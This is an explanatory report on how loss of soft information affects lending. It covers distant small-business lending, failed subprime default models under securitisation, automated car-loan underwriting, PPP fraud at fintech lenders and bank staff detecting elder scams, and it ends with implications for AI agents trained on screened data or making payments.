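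The bank seems to have identified its worst applicants about equally well online and in person. Many of the applicants it refused soon found a loan elsewhere, and about 25% of those borrowers defaulted, whichever way they had applied to the bank. If officers improved on the score, they probably did so mainly among applicants who were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

Some of the interview's value may also have come from making hard information more reliable. A firm's income significantly affected the interest rate on branch loans but not on online loans. Agarwal and Hauswald suggest that branch officers could easily check income against tax filings, whereas online applicants reported it themselves and could manipulate it.

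### Lenders moved further from their borrowers

The bank's online channel was part of a longer change. Petersen and Rajan (2002), in *Does Distance Still Matter?*, found that small American firms were borrowing from more distant lenders and dealing with them less personally. They used a 1993 survey of firms with fewer than 500 employees, which they describe in a working-paper version.

The average distance between firm and lender was 51 miles for relationships that began in the 1970s and 161 miles for those that began in the 1990s. Banks stayed closer than other lenders, but their average distance also grew, from 16 to 68 miles. The share of relationships that firms conducted mainly in person fell from 68% to 34%, as more firms dealt with their lenders by telephone and mail.

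The survey included only firms and relationships that had survived until 1993, which could have distorted the trend. If firms with distant lenders failed more often, fewer of the older distant relationships would remain in the data, and distance would appear to grow even if it hadn't. Petersen and Rajan checked for this by adding firms from a 1988 survey, because those firms had needed to survive for fewer years to be included. Their estimate of the growth in distance rose slightly, from 3.4% to 3.8% a year.

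They conjecture that credit bureaus and cheaper computing made the difference. A banker might once have known from experience that a firm usually kept an adequate balance. Bureaus increasingly recorded when a firm paid its bills and whom it failed to pay, and a lender hundreds of miles away could buy that record. Firms that kept financial records borrowed from lenders 9% further away than other firms did. Franchises, which usually have more standard accounts, borrowed from lenders 29% further away.

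Distant borrowers also no longer had to be the safest firms. Petersen and Rajan found no matching increase in lenders' losses, so the wider reach does not seem to have come from carelessness. They worried, though, that as lending to transparent firms became cheaper, lenders might stop making the effort to assess firms that were good risks but looked bad on paper. Their study measured the distance between firms and their existing lenders, so it could not count firms that lenders ignored.

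In *Is Lending Distance Really Changing?*, Adams, Brevoort and Driscoll (2021) analysed more than twenty years of later data on small-business lending. They found that average lending distances rose substantially, but distances at individual banks did not change. They trace the increase to a small group of lenders that make large numbers of small loans nationwide. The rising average therefore does not show that individual banks gave up local knowledge, and lending based on hard information seems to have grown alongside local lending.

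Mortgage lending has also remained largely local. Hampole and colleagues found that banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to approve an applicant who lived within five kilometres of a branch. This held even among applicants from the same place who had the same recorded credit risk. The link between distance and approval was about as strong in 2023 as in 1994. They suggest that the internet had opposing effects, helping lenders assess distant applicants but also bringing them more distant applicants who were poor risks.

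### Distant lending before the financial crisis

Lenders can also start lending at greater distances faster than their information improves. Granja, Leuz and Rajan (2018), in *Going the Extra Mile*, measured the distance from American banks' branches to the counties of their small-business borrowers. The average doubled from 175 miles in 2004 to 350 in 2007, then fell to about 200 after the 2008 crisis. This reversal suggests that the increase did not come from a lasting improvement in technology.

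In separate data on loans with a government guarantee, banks were more likely to write off a distant loan than one that a closer bank had made in the same county and year. For loans made in 2006 and 2007, the same proportional increase in distance raised the chance of a write-off two to three times as much as it had in 2003. The banks do not appear to have charged higher interest rates to make up for the extra risk.

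Granja and colleagues attribute the expansion to shifts in deposits. When the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2004, banks in areas with little competition passed on less of the increase to savers, so deposits grew faster in competitive areas. Banks there had more money than they could lend to good local borrowers, and many lent the excess in distant places where local banks were cutting back. The pattern was stronger at banks whose managers seemed more focused on short-term results, such as those who received a large share of their pay in bonuses and options.

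Missing soft information was probably only one reason these loans went bad. Some of the borrowers had come to distant banks because a local bank had stopped lending to them, so they may have been worse risks from the start. The government guarantee also gave lenders less reason to investigate. But a bank with a nearby branch could more easily have found out why a local lender had turned a firm away.

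## Mortgage default models that failed when lenders stopped screening

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to find out what it can about the borrower. That reason weakens if the lender plans to sell the loan. In securitisation, lenders sell loans into a large pool, and investors buy securities that pay out from the borrowers' repayments. The investors never meet the borrowers and can base their price only on the variables recorded for each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the interest rate.

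American subprime mortgages went mostly to people with a recent problem on their credit record. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans through securitisation in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this change helped make the industry's statistical models for forecasting defaults unreliable.

### Why selling loans discourages screening

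In their theory, a lender sees an applicant's hard information for free and can pay to learn more. It might discover that the applicant's job is at risk, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. The extra information is worth paying for when the hard information is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

A lender that keeps its loans uses what it learns to refuse bad borrowers, but one that sells them has less reason to, like Stein's loan officer in Little Rock, who did less research because he could not prove what he knew. Investors pay the same for loans to good and bad borrowers with the same recorded facts, so the lender does best by lending to both. In the theory, investors foresee this and pay less for such loans, but careful lenders get the lower price too, so the discount does not restore screening. Investors could typically return a loan only if it defaulted within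 three months.

Interest rates on new loans changed as the theory predicts. In 1997, the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value) explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%. Rates for borrowers with the same score also converged, and faster at low scores, where an officer's judgement should matter most. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes a stronger incentive for lenders, who gained from making loans that looked good on the reported variables even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower.

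### A model fitted on loans from 1997 to 2000

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 268,000 subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised roughly 35% of such loans. The model resembled one used by the rating agency Standard & Poor's. Its variables were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, whether the rate was fixed or adjustable, and whether the borrower would pay a penalty for repaying early. Each variable could have a different effect on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers did not have to prove their income. The researchers then used the model to predict how many loans from later years would default within two years.

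| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model predicted too few defaults every year. Between 2001 and 2004 its forecast halved, probably in part because borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 639.

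The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger. Low-documentation loans also had larger errors from 2003 on. When the researchers fitted separate models for the two kinds of loan and updated them each year, the error for 2006 was 20.1 percentage points on low-documentation loans and 9.8 on fully documented ones.

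The same method worked while securitisation was still uncommon. Models fitted to earlier low-documentation loans underestimated defaults on such loans from 1999 and 2000 by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

### Why a test on old data misses the problem

The earlier example shows how a model can pass every test and then fail. Of 1,000 applicants with the same weak credit score, 200 would default. The loan officer approves 720 of the 800 who would repay and 60 of the 200 who would default. The bank's records therefore show 60 defaults on 780 loans, a rate of 7.7%.

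Suppose the bank trains a model on half of these loans and tests it on the other half. The model predicts a default rate of about 7.7%, and the test confirms that rate for applicants whom an officer has approved. The bank then drops the interview and lends to everyone with that score, expecting to earn about 4.6 per loan. Instead, 20% of the borrowers default and the bank loses 4 per loan.

The bank could not have predicted the model's errors from its repayment records, because the 220 applicants whom the officer refused have no repayment history and the records don't include the officer's impressions. The bank had never found interviews worthwhile for applicants with strong scores, only 2% of whom would default, so the model's prediction for them stays correct. The errors appear only among applicants whom officers had been screening, which fits the pattern Rajan and colleagues found.

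This is a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that statistical relationships estimated from past behaviour can stop holding when people's incentives change. Using a longer loan history can make the problem worse, because it adds more loans made under screening. If the bank in the example combines its 780 old loans with the first 1,000 unscreened ones, the combined default rate is 14.6%, still well below the 20% it now faces.

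Updating the subprime model every year also removed only part of the error, which fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 for 2006 loans. These figures overstate the improvement lenders could have achieved at the time, because the researchers could use two-year outcomes that lenders did not yet have. At the start of 2006, a lender had full two-year records only for loans made before 2004. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60%, but not until November 2007.

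### How much falling house prices explain

Many of these loans might have gone bad even with careful screening, because house prices fell. A borrower who runs out of money cannot clear the debt by selling a house that is worth less than the mortgage.

Falling house prices cannot easily explain the earlier errors. A national house-price index first fell below its level of two years earlier in August 2007, so prices had generally risen over the first two years of loans made in 2004 or earlier. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans. By this estimate, house prices account for about 40% of the 2005 error and 60% of the 2006 error.

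Lost screening may not explain all of the remaining error. The model was fitted mostly to data from years of rising house prices, so it had little basis for estimating the effect of a fall, and state averages hide worse falls in particular neighbourhoods. Comparing low- and full-documentation loans helps with the second problem, because both kinds were concentrated in largely the same postal areas. But the errors for the two kinds were about equal in 2001 and 2002, when securitisation had already increased and the lost-screening theory predicts a gap. The American economy was also in recession for part of 2001, which may explain some of the early errors.

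Cheaper funding could also have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers knowingly. In that case, lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more, and interest rates for people with the same credit score should have varied more. The rates converged instead, which fits better with lenders no longer telling these borrowers apart.

### Loans on either side of a credit score of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for borrowers who were almost identical but whose loans differed in how easily lenders could sell them. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution about credit scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that investors in subprime loans adopted this figure as a rule of thumb. Lenders could then sell a loan more easily if the borrower's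 score was 621 than if it was 619.

About twice as many low-documentation loans from 2001 to 2006 were securitised just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often, despite slightly better scores and similar interest rates and loan-to-value ratios. Their default rate was higher by 10–25% of the average rate of about 5%, or roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The number of fully documented loans jumped similarly at a score of 600, but default rates on either side did not differ significantly, perhaps because the paperwork left less for a lender to discover.

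Bubb and Kaufman (2009), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agree that lenders screened more carefully below 620, but they trace the cutoff to the lenders' own rules. Closer investigation has a fixed cost per applicant, so it pays only when the risk of default is high enough. In their worked example, an interview is worthwhile only if more than about 7% of applicants would default. At that threshold, 7% of loans go bad without an interview and about 2.4% with one. Defaults would therefore jump at the cutoff even if the bank never sold a loan.

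Fannie Mae had told lenders to examine applicants with credit scores below 620 more closely, but it still bought their loans if the lender found good reasons to approve them. Lenders' software probably used the same threshold to refer applications for manual review, which could include an in-person interview.

Keys and colleagues had data only on securitised loans, so the smaller number they found below 620 could mean either that investors bought a smaller share or that lenders refused more applicants. Bubb and Kaufman's data also included loans that lenders had kept, so they could measure the share sold. For mortgages small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, they found that defaults jumped at 620 but the share sold did not. For larger mortgages, lenders did sell a smaller share below 620. Bubb and Kaufman think investors left more of those loans with the lenders to give them a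 reason to keep screening.

The best evidence for the original interpretation comes from Georgia and New Jersey. Both states passed strict laws against predatory lending in 2002, which made loans much harder to securitise, and later relaxed those laws. The jumps in loan numbers and defaults at 620 shrank while the strict laws were in force and soon returned afterwards. If lenders had chosen the cutoff for their own reasons, the jumps should not have changed with how easily they could sell loans. But Georgia's law also threatened lenders with unlimited punitive damages, so it may have directly changed how they screened.

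Other researchers have compared loans that lenders sold with similar ones they kept, with mixed results. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that adjustable-rate mortgages to prime borrowers (those with good credit) became delinquent at a 30% higher rate if lenders had sold them to private securitisers. In his baseline estimates for subprime mortgages, securitised loans defaulted less. Krainer and Laderman (2011), in *Mortgage Loan Securitization and Relative Loan Performance*, found that privately securitised loans did worse if they had adjustable rates but not if they had fixed ones. These comparisons are better at detecting whether lenders sold their worst loans than whether they stopped screening, because a lender that did not know which loans it would keep might screen all of them equally badly.

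The evidence at 620 therefore only weakly supports the claim that securitisation caused the lax screening. It does support the point about training data, whichever explanation of the cutoff is right. Borrowers just below 620 defaulted less because lenders had examined them more closely. A model trained on these loans could learn that a score of 619 is safer than one of 621, and it would be wrong as soon as lenders stopped the extra checks.

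### Automated car loans in the pandemic

Economic changes can also alter the relationship between recorded facts and defaults, even if lenders screen applicants as before. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compares automated and human underwriting (the assessment of loan applications) for American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The lenders' software approves some applications, rejects others and refers the rest to a credit analyst.

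At Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies, the chance of automated approval jumped at certain credit scores. Khoei compared similar borrowers using about 180,000 loans near these cutoffs. Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults between automatically approved loans and others. Afterwards, automatically approved loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year and 14.3 points more likely within three.

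The direction of this result is more believable than its size, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automated approval by only about 8.5 percentage points, so the method multiplies any difference in defaults at the cutoff by about 12. It would also multiply the effect of any other difference between loans on either side of the cutoff.

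A broader comparison found smaller increases. One-year default rates rose 1.2 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used human underwriters, and three-year rates rose 2.6 points more. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Lenders that choose full automation may differ in other ways, but these estimates do not depend on small jumps at a few cutoffs.

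Khoei argues that human underwriters understood what was happening sooner. Government support and pauses on debt payments had temporarily inflated credit scores, and an underwriter could guess which industries would lay people off. The loans they approved became smaller and shorter relative to automated loans, with lower loan-to-value ratios. The data record these terms but not the underwriters' reasons. Some of the advantage may have come from general caution, which a lender could easily have programmed into its software, and some from better judgement about individual borrowers.

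The gap narrowed in the third year after the shock. Khoei attributes this to lenders updating their models with post-pandemic data, but she infers the updates from the timing, and the economy was also recovering. Lenders could not retrain their models sooner because they had to wait to see who repaid. Lenders with human underwriters moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to manual review, probably because experienced staff were scarce.

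Khoei cites a randomised experiment on car loans in normal conditions, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned higher profits and had fewer defaults than loans underwritten by people. Her own results therefore do not mean that people usually make better lending decisions.

### When an AI agent would have the same fault

An AI agent can have the same problem as the mortgage models if the people it replaces used information that is missing from its training data, that information affected which cases ended up in the data, and nobody does the same screening once the agent takes over. For example, a company might train a purchasing agent on records of which suppliers delivered on time, when its human buyers had visited every factory and dropped the badly run ones. Cheap suppliers in the records look reliable because they all passed a visit, so the agent will overestimate how reliable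 new cheap suppliers are if nobody visits them.

Information about the principal can be missing in the same way. A good broker never proposes deals a client would hate, so the broker's records make the client look easy to please. An agent trained on those records could overestimate what the client will accept.

Training the agent to copy human decisions instead of predicting outcomes does not solve this. In the worked example, the agent would learn that officers approved 78% of applicants with the weak score, but not which ones. Whether it approved all of them or a random 78%, about 20% of its borrowers would default.

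The problem does not arise if people still screen cases before the agent sees them, or if the original decision-makers used only recorded facts. It is much smaller when the outcomes of refused cases are known, for example because rejected borrowers took similar loans elsewhere and their repayments appear in credit records.

Retraining on the agent's own results can correct its predictions if outcomes arrive quickly and conditions then stay stable. A purchasing agent might learn within weeks that its suppliers deliver late, while a mortgage lender may wait two years and make many more bad loans in the meantime. But retraining does not recover the lost information. Once the retrained model predicts that 20% of applicants with the weak score will default, the bank refuses them all, as it did earlier when its officer stopped looking. It also stops collecting data on them, so it may not notice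 if they become better risks.

Before it removes its loan officers, a bank can find the fault by lending to a small random sample of applicants without screening them. In the example, 100 such loans would produce about 20 defaults instead of the 8 the model predicts. The trial would lose 400, whereas interviewing the same applicants would have earned 160, but making the same mistake across the whole business would cost far more. Borrowers who default would also bear part of the cost, which is a serious objection when the loan is a mortgage.

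The bank could also have officers interview the people in the sample and record their impressions, but lend to all of them regardless. It would then learn whether the impressions predict repayment. If they don't, it could drop the interviews without losing anything useful.

Such a trial measures risk only under current conditions, so one run in 2019 would not have prepared a car lender for the pandemic. It can also miss changes in how applicants behave, because people in a small, unannounced trial still expect someone to check what they say. Some will become less honest once they learn that nobody does.

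## Fraud in automated pandemic lending and at the bank counter

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the American government created during the pandemic, gave lenders almost no reason to check what applicants told them. Private lenders made $793 billion of PPP loans to small businesses between April 2020 and May 2021. The government forgave a loan if the business kept its staff and spent the money on wages, rent and other approved costs. A business could borrow 2.5 times its average monthly payroll, counting no more than $100,000 a year per employee, so a self-employed person with no staff could get up to $20,833.

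The Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the program, guaranteed every loan in full and fixed the interest rate at 1%. It told lenders that a "minimal review of calculations" would be reasonable and that they could rely on borrowers' statements, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts in a critique. Lenders earned a fee of up to 5% of each loan, with higher percentages on smaller loans, according to Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*. The fees totaled $38 billion, an average of about $3,300 per loan.

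A PPP lender therefore lost nothing on a fraudulent loan, and it gave up the fee if it turned one down.

### Four signs of misreporting

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for signs of false applications throughout the program and compared traditional banks with fintech lenders, which take and process applications online, largely by software. Their 2021 working paper of the same title describes the method in detail. They examined 10.7 million loans for four main signs of misreporting.

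| Sign | What the researchers looked for | Gap between fintech lenders and banks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration problem | A company missing from state registers, already dissolved, or registered after 15 February 2020 | 2.8 |
| Shared home address | Several loans to one home address, not counting repeat loans | 2.9 |
| High pay | Implied pay per employee more than three times the local average for the industry | 9.4 |
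| Conflicting job numbers | At least three more jobs on an application for a separate relief grant than on the loan application | 5.9 |

Fintech loans showed every sign more often. The table shows the gaps that remained after the researchers adjusted for location, industry, type of business, loan size and number of jobs.

One modest house in suburban Chicago was the address for 14 loans, all to businesses that claimed ten jobs. Thirteen of the companies had registered shortly before their loans were approved. The relief grant gave applicants a reason to claim ten employees, because it paid $1,000 per employee up to $10,000. Among fintech borrowers who had also received the grant, 12.6% had claimed exactly nine more jobs for the grant than for the loan, compared with 0.5% of bank borrowers.

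Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so Griffin and colleagues checked them against five other measures (seven in the published version). They looked for loans that implied pay of almost exactly $100,000, loans for round amounts, and counties where an industry received more loans than the census had counted businesses in it. They also looked for clusters of near-identical loans and for borrowers with criminal records. One fintech lender made 938 loans of exactly $20,000 to "miscellaneous crop farming" businesses in Illinois, most of them in urban Chicago. Of the fintech loans with a main sign, 81.6% had at least one other sign or failed one of these checks, compared with 46.8% of bank loans with a main sign.

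The totals changed as the researchers received new data and revised their method. Dominitz lists the three versions from 2021 in *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud* (2022). The later figures come from *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, given to a congressional subcommittee. They match those in OpenCorporates' *Did rapid FinTech growth fuel PPP loan fraud?* (2024), which summarizes the published article.

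| Version | Loans with at least one main sign | Value |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.8 million | $76 billion |
| October 2021 | 2.1 million | $81.4 billion |
| December 2021 | 1.5 million | $68.9 billion |
| 2022 testimony and published article | 1.41 million | $64.2 billion |

In the August 2021 version, 31.4% of fintech loans and 11.6% of bank loans had at least one main sign. Texas McCombs gives later rates of 23% for fintech lenders and 12% for all lenders. The American Bankers Association, which lobbies for banks, cites a later version in which fintech lenders made 32.5% of all loans but 60.9% of the suspicious ones. Combined with the McCombs rates, those shares imply a rate of about 7% for banks. Both rates fell between versions, but the fintech rate remained about three times the bank rate. Fintech loans were much smaller, though, so banks made most of the suspicious loans by value.

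Griffin and colleagues report in their published article that suspicious lending by fintech lenders in 2021 was four times the level at the start of the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). In the paper's August 2021 version, the share of fintech loans with a main sign of possible fraud rose from about 10% to more than 40%, according to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*. The rush to pay out money in spring 2020 therefore cannot explain most of the suspicious fintech lending. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) dates 86% of the estimated fraud to the first nine months of the pandemic. That estimate also covers three other programs, so it could be right even if suspicious PPP lending by fintech lenders increased later.

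### An objection from one of the firms involved

Dominitz argues that the signs unfairly single out people who work alone from home. Blueacorn, an online service that found borrowers for two of the lenders with the most flagged loans, paid for his critique. At those two lenders, more than 90% of loans went to home addresses, and 99.8% went to businesses that reported a single job, compared with about 35% at banks. From March 2021, sole proprietors could base their loans on gross income instead of net. This change could make an honest applicant look overpaid and might explain part of the rise that year.

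The objection partly weakens the evidence from pay and home addresses. It does not explain the gap in registration problems, since that sign applies only to companies, or the crop farms in Chicago. But Dominitz is right that the study cannot establish how many flagged loans were fraudulent or how many fraudulent loans had no sign. Griffin, who owns a consultancy that investigates financial fraud, also has an interest here.

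### Did lost personal contact cause the fraud?

Fintech borrowers never met a loan officer and showed more signs of fraud, but Square and Intuit are evidence against the loss of soft information as the cause. Both lent online, yet they had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans of any lender. They already handled customers' payments, accounts or payroll, so they could see whether a business existed and roughly what it paid its staff. This information is private but hard, like borrowers' current-account records at the bank Agarwal and Hauswald studied. Two companies are a small sample, and both had reputations to protect, but they show that a lender could avoid most suspicious loans without meeting anyone.

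The study also could not detect the kind of fraud that personal contact would be most likely to prevent. All four signs of fraud come from records, so the study found mainly fraud that a computer could have caught. A local officer might know that a restaurant has six employees when its owner claims twelve. But if the owner also doubled the payroll figure, the pay per employee would look normal and the loan would show none of the four signs.

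Banks knew their customers better, but that knowledge was not necessarily soft information. Future Nexus' *Study Blames Fintech for Bad Data in the PPP Program* cites a Federal Reserve survey in which previous clients received over 90% of large banks' PPP lending and 30% of fintech lenders'. A bank that has processed a firm's wages for years knows that the firm is real. Someone who invented a company in July 2020 had no such history and had to apply elsewhere. The difference in fraud between banks and fintech lenders therefore partly reflects who applied to each.

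Research on banking relationships in the program has mostly measured speed and access, not fraud. Glancy, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimates that banks served existing borrowers five to nine days sooner than others. Qu (2025), in *Legacy Lending Relationships and Credit Rationing*, finds that relying on such relationships sped up payments but excluded firms that lenders knew little about, though automated lenders reached some of them. Neither result shows whether a relationship reduced fraud. A better test would compare fraud rates among old and new customers of the same lender.

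In the August 2021 version of the paper, lenders commonly made a second loan to a borrower whose first loan from them had looked suspicious. This suggests that a relationship with the borrower did not help if the lender ignored what it already knew.

### Weak incentives and missing checks

Every lender had the same guarantee and freedom from losses, so these alone cannot explain why some did so much worse. But the rest of their business differed. A bank that made bad loans could damage its standing with regulators and long-term customers, while Blueacorn, founded in April 2020 to bring in PPP applications, had little else to lose. The two lenders it worked with had the highest rates of suspicious loans in the August 2021 version, 51.7% and 46.5%. Each of the three largest fintech lenders earned more than $900 million in fees.

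Responsibility was also divided, because the six largest fintech lenders mostly made loans to applicants whom other online platforms had found. As with securitised mortgages, the company dealing with the borrower could pass the loan on, but here the government, rather than investors, bore the loss. Among fintech borrowers with several loans at one home address, 66% had used more than one lender, so a lender that looked only at its own files would have missed the duplication.

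Software could have done many of the missing checks, such as looking up a company in the state register before any payment. The SBA ran both the loan and grant programs, so it could have compared the job numbers reported to each. *Fraudulent loans and the United States paycheck protection program*, a study of fraud cases, found that most involved falsified tax data, which a loan officer with only the applicant's copy might also have accepted.

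*Screen Now, Save Later?* (Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, 2023) tested the effect of requiring proof of lost revenue. From January 2021, firms applying for a second loan had to have lost at least 25% of their revenue, but only those requesting more than $150,000 had to send proof with the application, such as bank statements or a tax return. The paper compared firms whose first loan was above $150,000 with firms whose first loan was smaller, before and after the change.

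Irregular loans fell among the firms that faced the new requirement. Many borrowers also began to ask for $150,000 or just under, especially those whose first loan had irregularities. This suggests they wanted to avoid sending documents. Aman-Rana and colleagues estimate that the rule reduced overpayments by about $3,550 per firm, or $744 million in total.

The fees, the guarantee and the amount of personal contact stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a hard check can reduce fraud by itself. But the saving was only about 1% of the $64.2 billion in suspicious loans. Most fintech loans were far below $150,000, and we can't tell from the study how the same rule would have affected them.

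The grant program and the disaster loans attached to it also suffered heavily from fraud, although the SBA ran both directly, without private lenders approving applicants. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, cite an estimate by the SBA's inspector general that 33% of that money was potentially fraudulent. The figure is not comparable with the PPP rates because the inspector general used different indicators, but it suggests that large-scale fraud could occur without lenders' fees when checks were weak.

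Applicants also learned from one another. The 2024 study matched members of 136 public social media groups to PPP loans. Suspicious loans were more common among members of groups that used words such as "sauce" and "method", slang for instructions for getting the money. Members also tended to use the fintech lender their group discussed most. Suspicious loans grew faster in places with more Facebook friendships in high-fraud areas, even compared with places that started with the same rate of suspicious loans. A lender with lax checks could therefore attract more dishonest applicants over time.

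The PPP evidence supports weak incentives and missing hard checks as causes of the fraud. The loss of soft information may also have contributed, but the data cannot show how much.

### What a teller can notice

Staff who meet customers have a clearer advantage when the customer is the victim. The account, signature and identity papers are all genuine, so checking them does not reveal the fraud, which lies in the reason for the payment. The bank lacks information about the principal, the customer whose money it is moving.

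AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, describes a case at a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio. A visibly shaken woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash, saying it was to buy her husband a boat, and refused a cheque or a transfer. The branch manager took her to a private office and asked about the boat, but she could not give any details. After 20 minutes, she explained that a man claiming to be a sheriff had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty and told her to feed the money into a cryptocurrency machine. He had been on hold for 40 minutes on her phone, which was in her car.

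A form would have recorded a customer withdrawing her own money to buy a boat. The manager noticed the customer's fear and knew that the request was unusual for her, but had to talk to her to find out what was happening. Even after they talked, the customer was not completely sure until the police confirmed that there was no warrant.

The manager had taken BankSafe, AARP's online training for bank staff. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports a six-month trial with more than 1,800 employees at nearly 500 branches in 11 states. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared trained employees with an untrained control group. Trained employees stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, or $865 each, compared with $54,384, or $70 each, in the control group. They also reported more than four times as many suspected cases.

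The difference in money saved depends heavily on one case. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the results a customer who avoided losing $500,000. The published averages imply that about 1,040 employees took the training. If one of them handled that case, the others saved an average of about $385 each, more than five times the control group's figure but well below the twelve times that AARP advertises.

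AARP's summaries mention a control group but not random assignment, so the trained employees may have been more interested in the problem or worked at more careful banks. Training may also have made staff more likely to record a case they would have handled anyway. The headline results do not count honest customers whom staff delayed by mistake.

AARP has an interest in the trial showing good results, because it created the training and awards a seal to banks that use it. The head of BankSafe also co-wrote the research report. AARP later used the trial to estimate that trained staff have saved older customers nearly $300 million since 2019.

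Stronger evidence that such judgement can be taught comes from health and social care. Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, randomly assigned 154 trainees to training or a control group. The training improved their decisions, according to *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, a later analysis of the trial. But the researchers scored the trainees on how well they agreed with experts about prepared online cases, in which someone else had already noticed the relevant facts and written them down.

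A teller can also misread a customer. Next Avenue reports that family members were responsible in 70% of the BankSafe cases in which staff saved money. A son who speaks for his mother at the counter may be stealing from her or helping her with a task she finds difficult, and the two can look the same.

### What software sees across many accounts

Automated detection is better at finding connections between cases that look normal individually. Griffin and colleagues recount that the inspector general traced $55.7 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in the SBA's disaster program to shared or suspicious IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Another $31.7 billion involved bank accounts that received several loans, or applicants who changed accounts after applying. An employee processing one application could not have seen these patterns.

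Scams against customers leave similar traces. A teller sees one frightened customer, while the bank that holds the scammer's account may see deposits from dozens of strangers. The payment looks suspicious only to someone who can see both the customer and the account. Notes on a customer's file can warn other branches of the same bank, but relatives who steal from a customer often take money from accounts at several banks.

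Banks and consumer groups have both asked American regulators to make such information easier to collect or share. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, wrote in 2025 that banks need to share data across industries and intervene in real time. The National Consumer Law Center wants official reports of suspicious activity to identify the accounts that receive stolen money. It also warns that broad anti-fraud rules can shut vulnerable people out of banking. Both groups are arguing for policies, and their comments do not measure how well shared data would work.

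The need has grown as payments have moved away from the counter. Consumer Federation of America's *Follow the Money* (2026) argues that payment apps and other changes have brought criminals closer to their victims. American Banker's *Bank-backed task force releases 'national strategy' for defeating scams* puts consumers' fraud losses at $12.5 billion, up 25% in a year. Criminals also gained new ways to reach people, so the rise does not prove that fewer conversations with bank staff caused the losses.

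Even accurate software produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million payments are scams, and that a program flags 80 of those along with 1% of the honest payments. Only one in 126 of the roughly 10,080 flagged payments is a scam. Blocking them all would anger thousands of customers. The program is more useful if it is used to select which customers to call, and a trained employee then asks them what the payment is for.

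### When an AI agent makes the payment

If a customer's AI agent makes the payment, the bank loses some of these signals but keeps others. It can still check the receiving account, because an account that collects money from many unrelated people looks just as suspicious whether they pay in person, through an app or through agents.

The customer's payment history would remain useful but be harder to interpret. An agent might pay new suppliers every week, split purchases between sellers and work at three in the morning. A bank whose software was trained on payments people made themselves could mistake this for fraud. If the bank relaxed its rules to avoid false alarms, it could miss a real change in the customer's behaviour. Shared IP addresses would also be weaker evidence of fraud if thousands of agents ran on the same company's servers.

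The bank would not see that the customer was shaken or had left her phone in the car, the signals that the manager in Ohio noticed first. Questions would help less if the agent answered them. The woman could not describe the boat, but an agent with the same instruction could find a suitable model and price in seconds and might give those details as the reason for the payment. The bank would need to question the customer herself, preferably through a channel that the agent does not control.

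The agent might notice some of what the bank no longer sees. If it could read the customer's messages, it might find the threat of arrest, which a teller could have learned about only by asking. It might also know that the customer had never shown interest in boats. But a scammer can coach a victim to mislead an agent, just as he can with a teller. An agent that receives only a typed instruction has less information than the teller did, and it may not know whether the customer or her son typed it. If a dishonest seller deceives the agent directly, the customer may show no fear because she does not know about the payment.

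Speed makes each of these problems worse. The conversation in Ohio took 20 minutes, and the customer used the time to reconsider. An agent could complete the payment before anyone could ask about it. A bank or an agent's developer could restore some of that time by delaying large payments to new recipients, though this would annoy customers making legitimate payments.

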